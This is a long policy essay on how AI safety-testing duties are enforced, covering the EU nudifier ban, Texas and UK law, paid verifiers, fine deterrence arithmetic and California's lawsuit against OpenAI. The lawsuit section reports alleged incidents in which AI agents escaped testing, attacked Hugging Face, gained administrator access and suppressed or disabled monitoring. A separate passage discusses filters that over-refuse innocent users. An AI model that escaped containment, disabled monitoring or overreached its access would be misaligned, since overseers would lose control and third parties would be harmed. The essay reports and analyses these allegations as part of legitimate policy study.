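The Act bars a *provider*, a company that puts an AI system on the market, from selling a system whose intended purpose is to generate the material. The authority has to prove that purpose. A tool for making nude pictures of people who consent remains lawful. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states in its recitals, the legislature's explanations of the articles, that safeguards for such a tool should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

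*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began to apply. Their main precaution appeared to be a checkbox asking users to confirm that they had consent. An uploader's confirmation is poor evidence that the person in the photo agreed, so these sites seem to clearly breach the ban, though no authority had yet ruled on them.

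**Systems without adequate safeguards.** A provider also may not sell a system with some other purpose, such as a general image editor or a chatbot, if all of these are true:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. A user can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

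An AI image editor that produces a nude only once, by accident, would probably not meet the first condition. One that produces nudes only after an expert has retrained the model might not meet the second.

**Deployers who make the material.** A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of generating the forbidden material. The authority has to prove that purpose, however safe or unsafe the system was. Under the recitals, this covers deployers who get round a lawful product's safeguards, but not accidents or a business that uses a badly protected editor for ordinary work. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a man uses AI at home to undress a photo of his former girlfriend, that is therefore a matter for criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place.

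In the table's terms, these are a ban on a product made for a use, a conditional ban, and a use prohibition that applies only to organizations and people acting professionally. Newspapers call all three "the nudifier ban", although they have little in common.

### A safety duty in the form of a prohibition

The case about safeguards is the important one for AI developers, and it is really a safety duty. Compare two ways of writing it:

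> Do not sell an editor that foreseeably undresses people and lacks adequate safeguards.

> If you sell an editor that would otherwise foreseeably undress people, give it adequate safeguards.

The same companies break both rules in the same circumstances. A company complies with both if its editor has adequate safeguards or if it sells no editor. In the trade press, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) also described a rule under which providers may not put these systems on the EU market "unless they come with adequate technical safeguards".

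Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer whose model failed a virus test, also sells a general image editor. Its staff collect photos of 200 people who have agreed to the test and type a plain request to undress each one. The editor produces a nude picture 120 times. Nobody modified the software, and a second run gives about the same result, so Calder can't lawfully sell the editor as it is. Calder trains the model to refuse and adds a filter that checks every picture before the user sees it. In the next run, one nude picture gets through.

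Whether Calder may now sell the editor depends on what "adequate" means. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. If competitors' editors let through one picture in 2,000, Calder's safeguards may be behind the state of the art, and a fair comparison would need many more than 200 trials. If somebody posts a phrase that defeats the filter after release, Calder must also take reasonable steps to correct the fault.

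Paragraph 1a doesn't require Calder to test anything. An untested editor that happened to have excellent safeguards would be lawful. But a company that hasn't tested its editor doesn't know whether its safeguards work and would struggle to show that they "demonstrably" do, so the prohibition gives it a strong reason to test.

The wording leaves serious doubt about how strict the requirement is. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which resembles an obligation of result, while "reasonable and adequate" resembles a duty of care. One explanatory passage in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* supports the duty of care, since it describes providers of general systems as having to take only reasonable and adequate measures. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. A duty of care is also more practical, because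 if "reliably" meant "always", probably no company could sell an image editor in Europe. OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of people, but users can get round the blocks (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

Any safety duty could, it seems, count as a prohibition, since a law that requires cars to have brakes also bans cars without them. That is a good reason not to classify a law by its title. But placing a rule in Article 5 of the AI Act, titled "Prohibited AI practices", still has consequences. Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The article also has no threshold for computing power, so a startup with a small image model has to comply along with the largest developers.

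The rule is hard to apply to open-weight models, because other people can remove the safeguards after downloading them. Koever reports that the group AlgorithmWatch warned against making developers liable for every conceivable misuse, because this would hamper research and leave the market to the big companies. She writes that under the new rules, somebody who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. According to the recitals, corrective measures should also be reasonable given how a developer distributes its system. It is unclear how much work counts as a "significant technical modification". If anyone could remove the refusals in ten minutes by following a guide, an authority might say that the original developer never had adequate safeguards.

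### Texas bans intentions and rewards testing

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its prohibitions depend on intent, while the EU's depend on what a company could foresee. The act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also prohibits developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

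The Texas act's "sole intent" standard is hard to meet. A nudifier with no other function might meet it. A general image editor would not, even if its developer knew that it undressed people on request, because the developer also intended it for other uses. So the Texas act, like Europe's law, covers systems made for the purpose, but it has no equivalent of Europe's rule on safeguards. If both laws had been tested on the Grok feature, Europe's could have required safeguards, but the Texas provision on images would probably not have applied.

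The Texas act doesn't require testing, but it gives a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing. A company also has a defense if it discovers the violation through an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk-management framework such as NIST's, or if someone else used its system in a prohibited way.

The credit corrects a problem with a pure intent rule, which may make it safer for a developer not to test. If a developer tests its model, finds that the model encourages suicide and sells it anyway, the test report is evidence of what it knew, while a developer that never tested has no such report. The defense makes testing less risky. The European rule doesn't need this correction, since a company that failed to foresee an obvious result gains nothing by its ignorance. But the Texas approach is much easier on a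 small developer that meant no harm and lacked the means to anticipate what its customers would do. In return, Texas accepts some preventable harm, and how much depends on how many developers would test anyway.

### When passing a test means refusing a use

A testing duty can lead to restrictions on users without forbidding them anything. Suppose the law says that a model must not give novices meaningful help in growing a dangerous virus, and Calder's model fails. Calder could take the relevant papers out of the training data, train the model to refuse, filter its answers, or offer the full model only to laboratories it has checked. Each fix would take something away from some users. The European recitals list "refusal training" and "usage restrictions" among the safeguards that a provider of image software could adopt.

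A vaccine researcher whose question is refused might reasonably say that the state has prohibited her work with AI. Calder, the developer, refused her only because answering would have broken the law. Her complaint is stronger if every developer has the same duty, because then she can't take her question to a competitor. A refusal that every company makes for the same legal reason is much closer to a public rule than to one company's private choice, which the market can correct.

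It still isn't a use prohibition. The researcher commits no offense by asking, or by finding another way to get the answer. Calder also chooses the means, so it can look for one that restricts her less, such as an account for verified laboratories. Under a use prohibition, she would have no lawful way to do the work with AI unless the legislature had written an exception for her.

In one respect, refusals can be worse for her than a statute. A legislature that forbids an activity has to say what the activity is, and a court can decide that vaccine research isn't covered. A user blocked by a developer's filter gets no such hearing. Suppose users send 1,000 questions about viruses, of which 5 come from people with bad intentions. If a test counts only harmful answers, a filter that blocks those 5 and 200 innocent questions passes, while one that blocks 4 of the 5 and only 10 innocent questions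 fails. Calder therefore has a strong reason to choose the first filter. A regulator could reduce the problem by also measuring wrongful refusals and setting a limit on both, but this would be difficult because somebody would have to decide which of the 1,000 questions were innocent.

Governments can also press developers to copy public prohibitions into their private rules. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, the Commission expects providers to exclude prohibited practices in their contracts with deployers, for example in the terms of use. These practices are already illegal, but the contract term lets the provider enforce the ban too, because it can cut off a deployer that breaks the term without waiting for a court to act.

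### When a ban gets in the way of a test

Prohibitions can also obstruct testing. To find out whether a model will produce child sexual abuse images, a tester has to ask for one. If the model produces one, the tester has made an illegal image. In Britain, it is a crime to create or possess such images, even if they are AI-generated. The threat of prosecution kept developers from running the tests, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*.

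The difficulty arises when the model's output is itself illegal. It doesn't arise with nerve agents, for example, because a tester can ask a model for help making one and read the answer without making it.

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April 2026, bans products made for a particular use. Under the section, it is an offense to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The ban is aimed at people who further train an ordinary image model on abuse images. A government factsheet on the Act says that the offense "will not criminalise AI developers". The offense does not cover a general model that could produce such images but that nobody made or adapted to do so, whereas the European rule would cover that model if its safeguards were inadequate.

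On its own, the offense would have made research harder, since a charity that obtained one of these modified models to study it would possess something illegal. The Act therefore includes what the factsheet calls a Technology Testing Defence. Ministers may permit relevant organizations to possess these models for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what they can do. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government's November 2025 press release announcing the plan, said that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorized testers. The defense also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025).

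In its final form, the defense lets ministers protect testers they choose, so a developer can't rely on good intentions alone. This limit has a sensible purpose, since offenders could exploit an exemption for anyone who claimed to be testing. But it also means that an unauthorized small developer can't check its own model without legal risk. The scheme permits tests but doesn't require them. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. In late July 2026, the generator offense was still not in force.

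The European regulation handles testing less evenly. Its recitals accept red-teaming for child abuse material where national law provides a defense, so a tester's legal position may differ between member states. The recitals have no similar passage for images of adults. Mantzarlis and his co-author faced the difficulty of testing for such images when they checked ten nudifier sites. They didn't want to undress a real person without consent, so they uploaded a photorealistic picture of somebody who doesn't exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and six returned a nude version for free. But the prohibition protects only identifiable people, so a site could argue that the test didn't show how it handles photos of real people.

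Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get a full view of how the sites process images or set up a protected form of testing with photos that people donate for the purpose. The regulation arguably already allows the second option, because it doesn't forbid pictures made with the donor's explicit consent. But few testers will want to be the first to risk prosecution by relying on that argument. Nor would this option work for child abuse images, because children can't consent.

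## How a breach is found and punished

How hard it is to catch a developer depends on what it did wrong. Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer from the earlier examples, releases a model in California without the test summary that SB 53 requires. Anyone who looks online can see that the summary is missing. If Calder publishes results for ten tests but ran only nine, outsiders have no reason to doubt the tenth. If it ran all ten but left the tenth to a careless contractor, most of Calder's own staff may not know anything is wrong.

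### Learning what happened inside the company

Since August 2, 2026, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act have allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. It can evaluate a model through the developer's ordinary interface or with deeper access, which may include source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do this. It may evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that withholds documents, supplies misleading ones or refuses access to the model risks the same fine as one that skipped its tests.

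An evaluation shows what a model does now, which may differ from what the developer knew at release. Suppose Calder reported that its model doesn't help novices grow a virus, but the Commission's experts find that it does. Calder may have tested badly, lied, or changed the model since. The experts need the old test records to tell which.

Companies don't always hand over the records an investigator demands. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, and his office served a subpoena on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta says OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell his office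 that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, roughly three times the 27 incidents it had publicly disclosed, but Bonta says the company refused to give details of them all.

Employees can fill some of these gaps, because somebody at Calder knows that the tenth test never took place. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. These protections cover only employees, so they exclude the careless contractor. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

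Incident reports are of limited use because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped, since the deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A government that relies on developers to report themselves therefore also relies on their monitoring, and would benefit from taking reports from victims and outside researchers too.

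### Verifiers and who pays them

An independent verifier could look at Calder's records before anything goes wrong. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed proposal for such verifiers. To get a license, an organization would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the organization's benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get a developer to correct weaknesses, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the plan was adequate and the organization was independent of the AI industry.

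The largest developers would each have to hire a licensed verifier. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the verifier could see unredacted records and assessments at any time. It could therefore ask Calder for the raw data from the tenth test, which readers of the published summary cannot do.

However, the developer chooses and pays its verifier, and Sexton warns that this could turn verifiers into rubber stamps. The small number of customers makes the conflict of interest worse. An accounting firm with 500 clients can afford to lose one, but if five companies need a verifier and one verifier serves two of them, a harsh report could cost it half its income from this work. Calder wouldn't have to threaten its verifier, because it could hire a different one the next year.

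The bill's main penalty is that a verifier can lose its license. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, obsolete methods, a loss of independence, and verified models that fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. A verifier can avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, but the developer failed to act on it. This gives verifiers a reason to record every weakness they find. It may also tempt them to bury serious warnings in a long list of minor ones, since a recommendation protects the license even if the developer overlooks it.

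The threat of revocation also works only if someone discovers the failure. A lenient report pleases the customer immediately, but the danger it missed may not be discovered for years, if ever. The bill would also require disclosure of funding sources and a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent. In the separate yearly audit of a developer's framework, the auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, though the developer could still pay for the audit.

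Companies outside AI also pay their own auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) take this arrangement as a starting point but want to add disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

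Alternatively, developers could pay into a common fund from which a neutral body hires the verifiers. Developers would still bear the cost, but Calder couldn't punish a harsh report by taking its money elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Having a neutral body choose the verifiers seems clearly better than letting developers choose them, provided the body is competent. California has so far worked on accreditation. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's legislature passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

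Stan also reported that the AI usage for an investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, cost about $400,000. OpenAI paid for it in credits. The payment doesn't seem to have kept METR from publishing unflattering findings, but an investigator that can't afford its own inquiry needs the goodwill of the company it is investigating.

Even a well-paid and honest verifier may miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can an auditor rule out that the company has materially deceived it. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. If Calder made up its tenth test and prepared the paperwork carefully, a verifier working at that level might well believe the test had been run.

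### When the agency runs out of time

Government testers need adequate public funding, though they don't need developers' money. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has an annual budget of $10 million or $15 million, depending on the source. One inquiry as expensive as METR's would use about 3% of the larger figure, and 37 would use nearly all of it, leaving little for salaries.

The budget matters for enforcement because of deadlines like the one in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, which would let a developer release a model untested if CAISI ran late. Suppose CAISI has four teams and each takes a month to test a model. If developers submit seven models in one month, three are released untested without anyone breaking the law. Developers only have to submit the model and wait, so CAISI's capacity limits how much testing the law can guarantee.

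A developer could also exploit the queue. If Calder is worried about its new model, it can submit the model in a crowded month like April and hope it is one of the three CAISI doesn't reach. CAISI could test the most worrying model first, but it would have to guess which one that was before testing any.

If the deadline were paused until CAISI had finished testing, developers would bear the delay instead, which would give them a strong reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI budget. When models can be released once the deadline passes, even if testing is unfinished, developers have a reason to be content with a small budget. Charging developers a fee for each evaluation could pay for more teams, and it wouldn't create the problem that a verifier's fee does as long as developers couldn't choose their tester.

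### From false statements to withdrawal

The mildest sanction is for making false statements. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its own framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. On its own, this rule would give developers a reason to say nothing about their tests. California avoids this by also requiring them to publish safety information.

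Fines come next, and their ceilings differ enormously.

| Law or bill | Breach | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A missing or false report, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | A breach of similar duties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A breach of the disclosure or verification duties | $1 million per violation per day |
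| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day |
| AI Act (EU), duties on models | For example, failing to test or mitigate systemic risk | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act (EU), prohibited practices | For example, selling an image editor without adequate safeguards against nonconsensual nudes | 7% of worldwide yearly turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |

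New York's legislature had originally passed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, and the governor's amendments cut them to a tenth.

Under the EU AI Act, Calder risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover if it doesn't test whether its language model helps people grow viruses, but up to 7% if it sells an image editor without adequate safeguards against nonconsensual nudes. Both are failures to make a product safe, and the first could kill far more people. The second carries a higher fine because it falls under Article 5, where the ceiling is 7% for every breach. European lawmakers evidently consider a prohibited practice worse than a neglected duty, which gives campaigners a reason to ask for new safety duties to be written as prohibitions. But lawmakers could raise the ceiling for untested models to 7% without prohibiting any use of AI.

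An order to fix the problem is often more useful than a fine, because a fine leaves an unsafe model on the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk, and can fine one that doesn't. It can talk to the developer first and make the developer's promises binding. For Calder, an order might mean rerunning the tenth test under supervision or adding a filter that catches questions about viruses.

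The most severe sanction is withdrawal. Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In the United States, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the developer could request a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Willful violations would be crimes. The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have ruled out an order like the one against Anthropic's models in June 2026 if officials had based it on that risk.

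### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain by doing so. Let *G* be what it gains by releasing a model untested, *F* the fine, and *p* the probability that an authority finds the breach and imposes the fine. The average cost of breaking the rule is *pF*, so the fine deters the company only if

> *pF* > *G*

Suppose Calder has revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $1.67 billion a month. Proper testing would delay its new model by one month, and the model would raise monthly revenue by 10%. Calder would gain about $167 million by releasing the model untested, ignoring the costs of running it and of the tests.

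A fine capped at $1 million can't deter Calder even if *p* is 1, because Calder would pay $1 million to earn $167 million. California could in principle count several violations, but to match that gain it would need to prove 167 of them and impose the maximum fine for each.

Under the EU's 3% ceiling, the largest possible fine is $600 million, so Calder is better off complying if *p* is above 167/600, or about 28%. With a 7% ceiling, the fine could reach $1.4 billion and *p* would only need to exceed about 12%.

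Calder's size doesn't affect these percentages. If its turnover is *T*, a month's delay costs 0.1 × *T*/12 and the fine is 0.03 × *T*. Dividing one by the other removes *T*:

> *p* > 0.1 / (12 × 0.03) ≈ 0.28

The gain and the fine both grow in proportion to the company's size, so the *p* needed to deter a breach is the same for large and small companies. It rises with the length of the delay, though. If testing takes three months, *p* has to be above 83%. If it takes four, the gain exceeds the largest possible fine, and even certain punishment wouldn't deter. Quick testing therefore makes a duty easier to enforce, which is another reason to pay for enough testers.

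The result is different for a company that earns most of its money outside AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, 3% would be about $12 billion. If a month's head start for a new model were worth $500 million to Alphabet, a 4% chance of the full fine would cancel the gain. Alphabet would face a stronger deterrent than a smaller rival that sells only AI, because its search advertising revenue would increase the possible fine.

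These calculations use maximum fines, but authorities often impose much less. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the fine must be proportionate. If the likely fine is a quarter of the maximum, Calder complies only if *p* is above 111%, so a month's head start would be profitable even if the Commission caught every breach.

A $1 million fine is sometimes enough, though. If writing the honest summary that SB 53 requires costs Calder $200,000 of staff time, the fine deters it from publishing nothing as long as *p* is above 20%, and *p* should be close to 1 because anyone can see that a report is missing. The cap is still much too low for a developer that wants to hide a bad result that would drive away customers, or to release a dangerous model after promising in its framework not to, because the gain is again in the millions or hundreds of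 millions.

Daily fines work well against a company that refuses to stop. Under the July FRONTIER text, Calder would pay at most $30 million for a single violation that lasted a month, far less than its $167 million gain. But if the Commerce Secretary suspended the model and Calder kept selling it for a month, the fines could reach $300 million, and officials would almost certainly notice a model on public sale. An order followed by heavy daily fines could therefore do a good deal to deter companies, even if the government rarely catches the original breach.

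Besides the money it loses to the authorities, Calder might lose customers, staff or a government contract when people learn that it skipped a test. A rational company would add these losses to *F*. Their size is uncertain, and a company that expects its customers to care more about price than about virology testing will add very little.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, using state laws that weren't written for AI. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, such as a factory's fumes over a neighborhood. Bonta argues that the way OpenAI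 tests its models is a public nuisance.

His case is mostly about testing before any release. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, he says, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. He also says it failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was secure. In one incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

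The allegation about safeguards poses a problem for testing in general, because testers often need to switch safeguards off. The sensible reading is that a developer may do so if it contains the model better. A testing duty without a containment requirement could make the public less safe, because it would require more experiments of the kind Bonta complains about.

OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the statement Boone quotes, its spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. But Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes Bonta's charge that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation.

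Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also asks for the return of money that people lost through the practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would come to

> 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which happens to be about what METR's inquiry cost in AI usage. If the court instead counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, a million customers would mean $5 billion. California courts decide what counts as one violation case by case, so nobody can say in advance whether this law is a trivial threat to a developer or a grave one.

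Surrendering profits is not a complete remedy on its own. Calder would lose its $167 million gain only if the state caught it, so without a fine, breaking the rule would still pay on average. Adding the surrender to a fine helps, because the condition for deterrence becomes *pF* > (1 − *p*)*G*. Under a 3% ceiling, the probability of detection *p* needed to deter Calder drops from 28% to about 22%.

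The order may be the most valuable part of the suit, because a judge could require better isolation, monitoring and disclosure while OpenAI's customers went on using its products as before. But the case is at an early stage, and Bonta still has to prove his allegations. On November 23, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported only the filing and his reasons for it.

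### Victims, insurers and government buyers

Victims can also enforce safety by suing. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer owed them reasonable care and failed to take it, and that the failure caused their injury. A legal duty to test makes the failure to take care easier to prove. A developer that skips a required test has broken a rule written to prevent that kind of injury, and many American courts treat this as strong or even conclusive proof of carelessness. If no such duty exists, lawyers can argue for months about whether a sensible company would have tested its model for help with pathogens.

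Product liability can go further, since a maker may be liable for a defective product however careful it was. American courts haven't settled how far this applies to AI models. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on claims including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), which also lists the claims. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reported that, as evidence of danger, the state describes a 16-year-old's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General also wants Altman to pay personally.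 Personal liability could be a stronger deterrent than any corporate fine, since the person who decides to skip a test usually doesn't pay the company's penalties.

The EU has made such cases easier to win. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link. But under Article 10, a court must presume the defect if the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage they suffered. A court must also presume it if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to. The company can rebut either presumption.

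Suppose Calder never tested its model for a certain danger, and the model then injured somebody in that way. If the skipped test was a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect people from that kind of injury, the victim wouldn't have to explain how a neural network went wrong, which might be impossible. Calder would have to show that its model wasn't defective. Article 55 of the AI Act may or may not count as such a requirement. Calder would argue that it protects Europe against systemic risks and not individuals against particular injuries, and courts will have to decide whether it can do both. The directive compensates only people, for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so a business that loses money can't use it.

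Lawsuits are a poor protection against the largest disasters. In the earlier example, an accident that would cost $5 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so the expected harm is $5 billion. If Calder is worth $500 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is only $500 million. Calder therefore has a financial reason to care about only a tenth of the expected harm. Victims also can't sue until the harm has happened, which is too late to prevent a pandemic.

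Insurance can make Calder pay now for some of this future liability. Suppose an insurer offers Calder $1 billion of cover. It estimates the yearly chance of a full claim at 1 in 100 if Calder doesn't test its models and 1 in 500 if it does. Expected claims are then $10 million a year without testing and $2 million with it, so Calder might save about $8 million a year by testing. That is eight times California's maximum fine for one violation. The insurer can ask for the test results and charge more if Calder doesn't provide them, so it doesn't have to catch Calder in a breach.

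But insurers have little experience from which to estimate those chances, and they may prefer to exclude AI from their policies altogether. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' pending requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier AI companies to carry explicit cover for AI risks when selling to the state. No insurer will cover $5 trillion, so insurance doesn't solve the problem of the largest disasters either.

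Governments can also enforce testing through their own purchasing. A health ministry can refuse to buy any model without an outside audit, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defense. In the United States, a contractor that lies about its tests to get paid may have to pay three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, which can be far more than SB 53's maximum penalty if the contract is large. A purchasing condition doesn't prohibit the untested model, because everyone else can still buy it. The condition therefore affects only companies that want the government's business, and officials who badly want the newest model may waive the audit.

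### Which sanctions leave users alone

Every sanction short of withdrawal can work without making any use of AI illegal. The developer pays the fine, the damages or the higher premium, and it breaks the law by testing badly or reporting falsely, regardless of what its customers do. The July text of the FRONTIER Act explicitly separates rules for developers from rules on use. It would have overridden state laws on frontier developers' disclosure and verification but left states free to regulate how deployers and users employ AI.

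Users may still lose some answers to a new filter, or pay more if the developer passes on its costs. Those losses are real, but they aren't bans on use, just as requiring brakes can raise the price of a car without banning the buyer from driving anywhere.

These sanctions seem sufficient for a developer that can fix its model, has assets within the government's reach, and would lose more by breaking the rule than it gains. The $1 million caps in California and New York are more than a developer gains by failing to file paperwork, but less than it gains by releasing a valuable model in breach of the rule. The European ceiling can exceed the gain from such a release if testing takes weeks, the Commission catches a fair share of breaches, and it fines close to the maximum.

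Some developers won't fit that description. Calder may find it can't make its model safe and decide that a four-month lead over its competitors is worth the largest fine the law allows. Or it may have too little money to pay for the harm it could cause. An authority can then either accept the release or stop it, but stopping it means Calder's customers lose the model too.

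## Whether blocking a release amounts to banning its uses

An order that stops Calder's release takes the model away from everyone. A customer who wanted help growing a virus loses it, and so does a customer who wanted help with poems. Someone who doubts that a government can enforce testing without prohibiting uses could build an argument on that fact:

> 1. A government can enforce a duty only if a company loses more by breaking it than it gains.
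> 2. For the largest developers, only a blocked release is a large enough loss.
> 3. Blocking a release removes every use of the model.
> 4. Removing every use of a model prohibits those uses.

If all four claims are true, a government that wants the largest developers to test their models has to be ready to prohibit uses.

### What a breach has to cost

The claim that a developer must lose more than it gains by breaking a testing rule is roughly right. Some developers would test out of conscience or fear of bad publicity, but a government that relies on this isn't enforcing the rule. A government could also run the tests itself, as the European Commission can, but it would still need the threat of a fine to get access to the model.

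Fines can be large enough to deter developers from skipping safety tests, so blocking a release is not always necessary. Under the EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover, a month's head start is no longer profitable once the chance of a full fine passes about 28%. In California, only losing the release is a large enough penalty, because the $1 million cap on fines is trivial beside the profits from a new model, though legislators could raise the cap.

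It has more force when a model fails its test and nobody knows how to fix it. Releasing the model would then gain Calder everything it could earn over its commercial life, rather than a month's head start. In the earlier example the model was worth $167 million a month, or about $2 billion a year, and a single fine of $600 million wouldn't make Calder give that up. The daily fines in the July FRONTIER text might, since they could reach $3.65 billion a year. But they punish a company for defying a suspension, so they only work together with a block.

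The choice of sanction matters less here than the argument suggests. If a fine were so large that Calder chose to keep the failed model off the market, its customers would lose the model just as they would if an official blocked it. Customers go without an unsafe model whenever a developer obeys a law against releasing one. A skipped test is different, because Calder can pay the fine, run the test and release the model if it passes.

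### One model or one activity

The rest of the argument depends on two meanings of "use". Suppose people can choose between three models that differ in how well they do three tasks.

| Task | Calder's new model | A rival's model | Calder's old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a cover letter | Well | Well | Well |
| Find security flaws in hospital software | Well | Fairly well | Badly |
| Plan a vaccine experiment | Well | Badly | Badly |

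An authority that blocks Calder's new model stops people from using that model for anything, but they may still do the same things with other models. A legislature that forbids people to plan vaccine experiments with AI prohibits that activity with every model, no matter who makes it or how safe it is. The argument that blocking a release amounts to banning its uses treats the loss of one model as if it were a ban on an activity.

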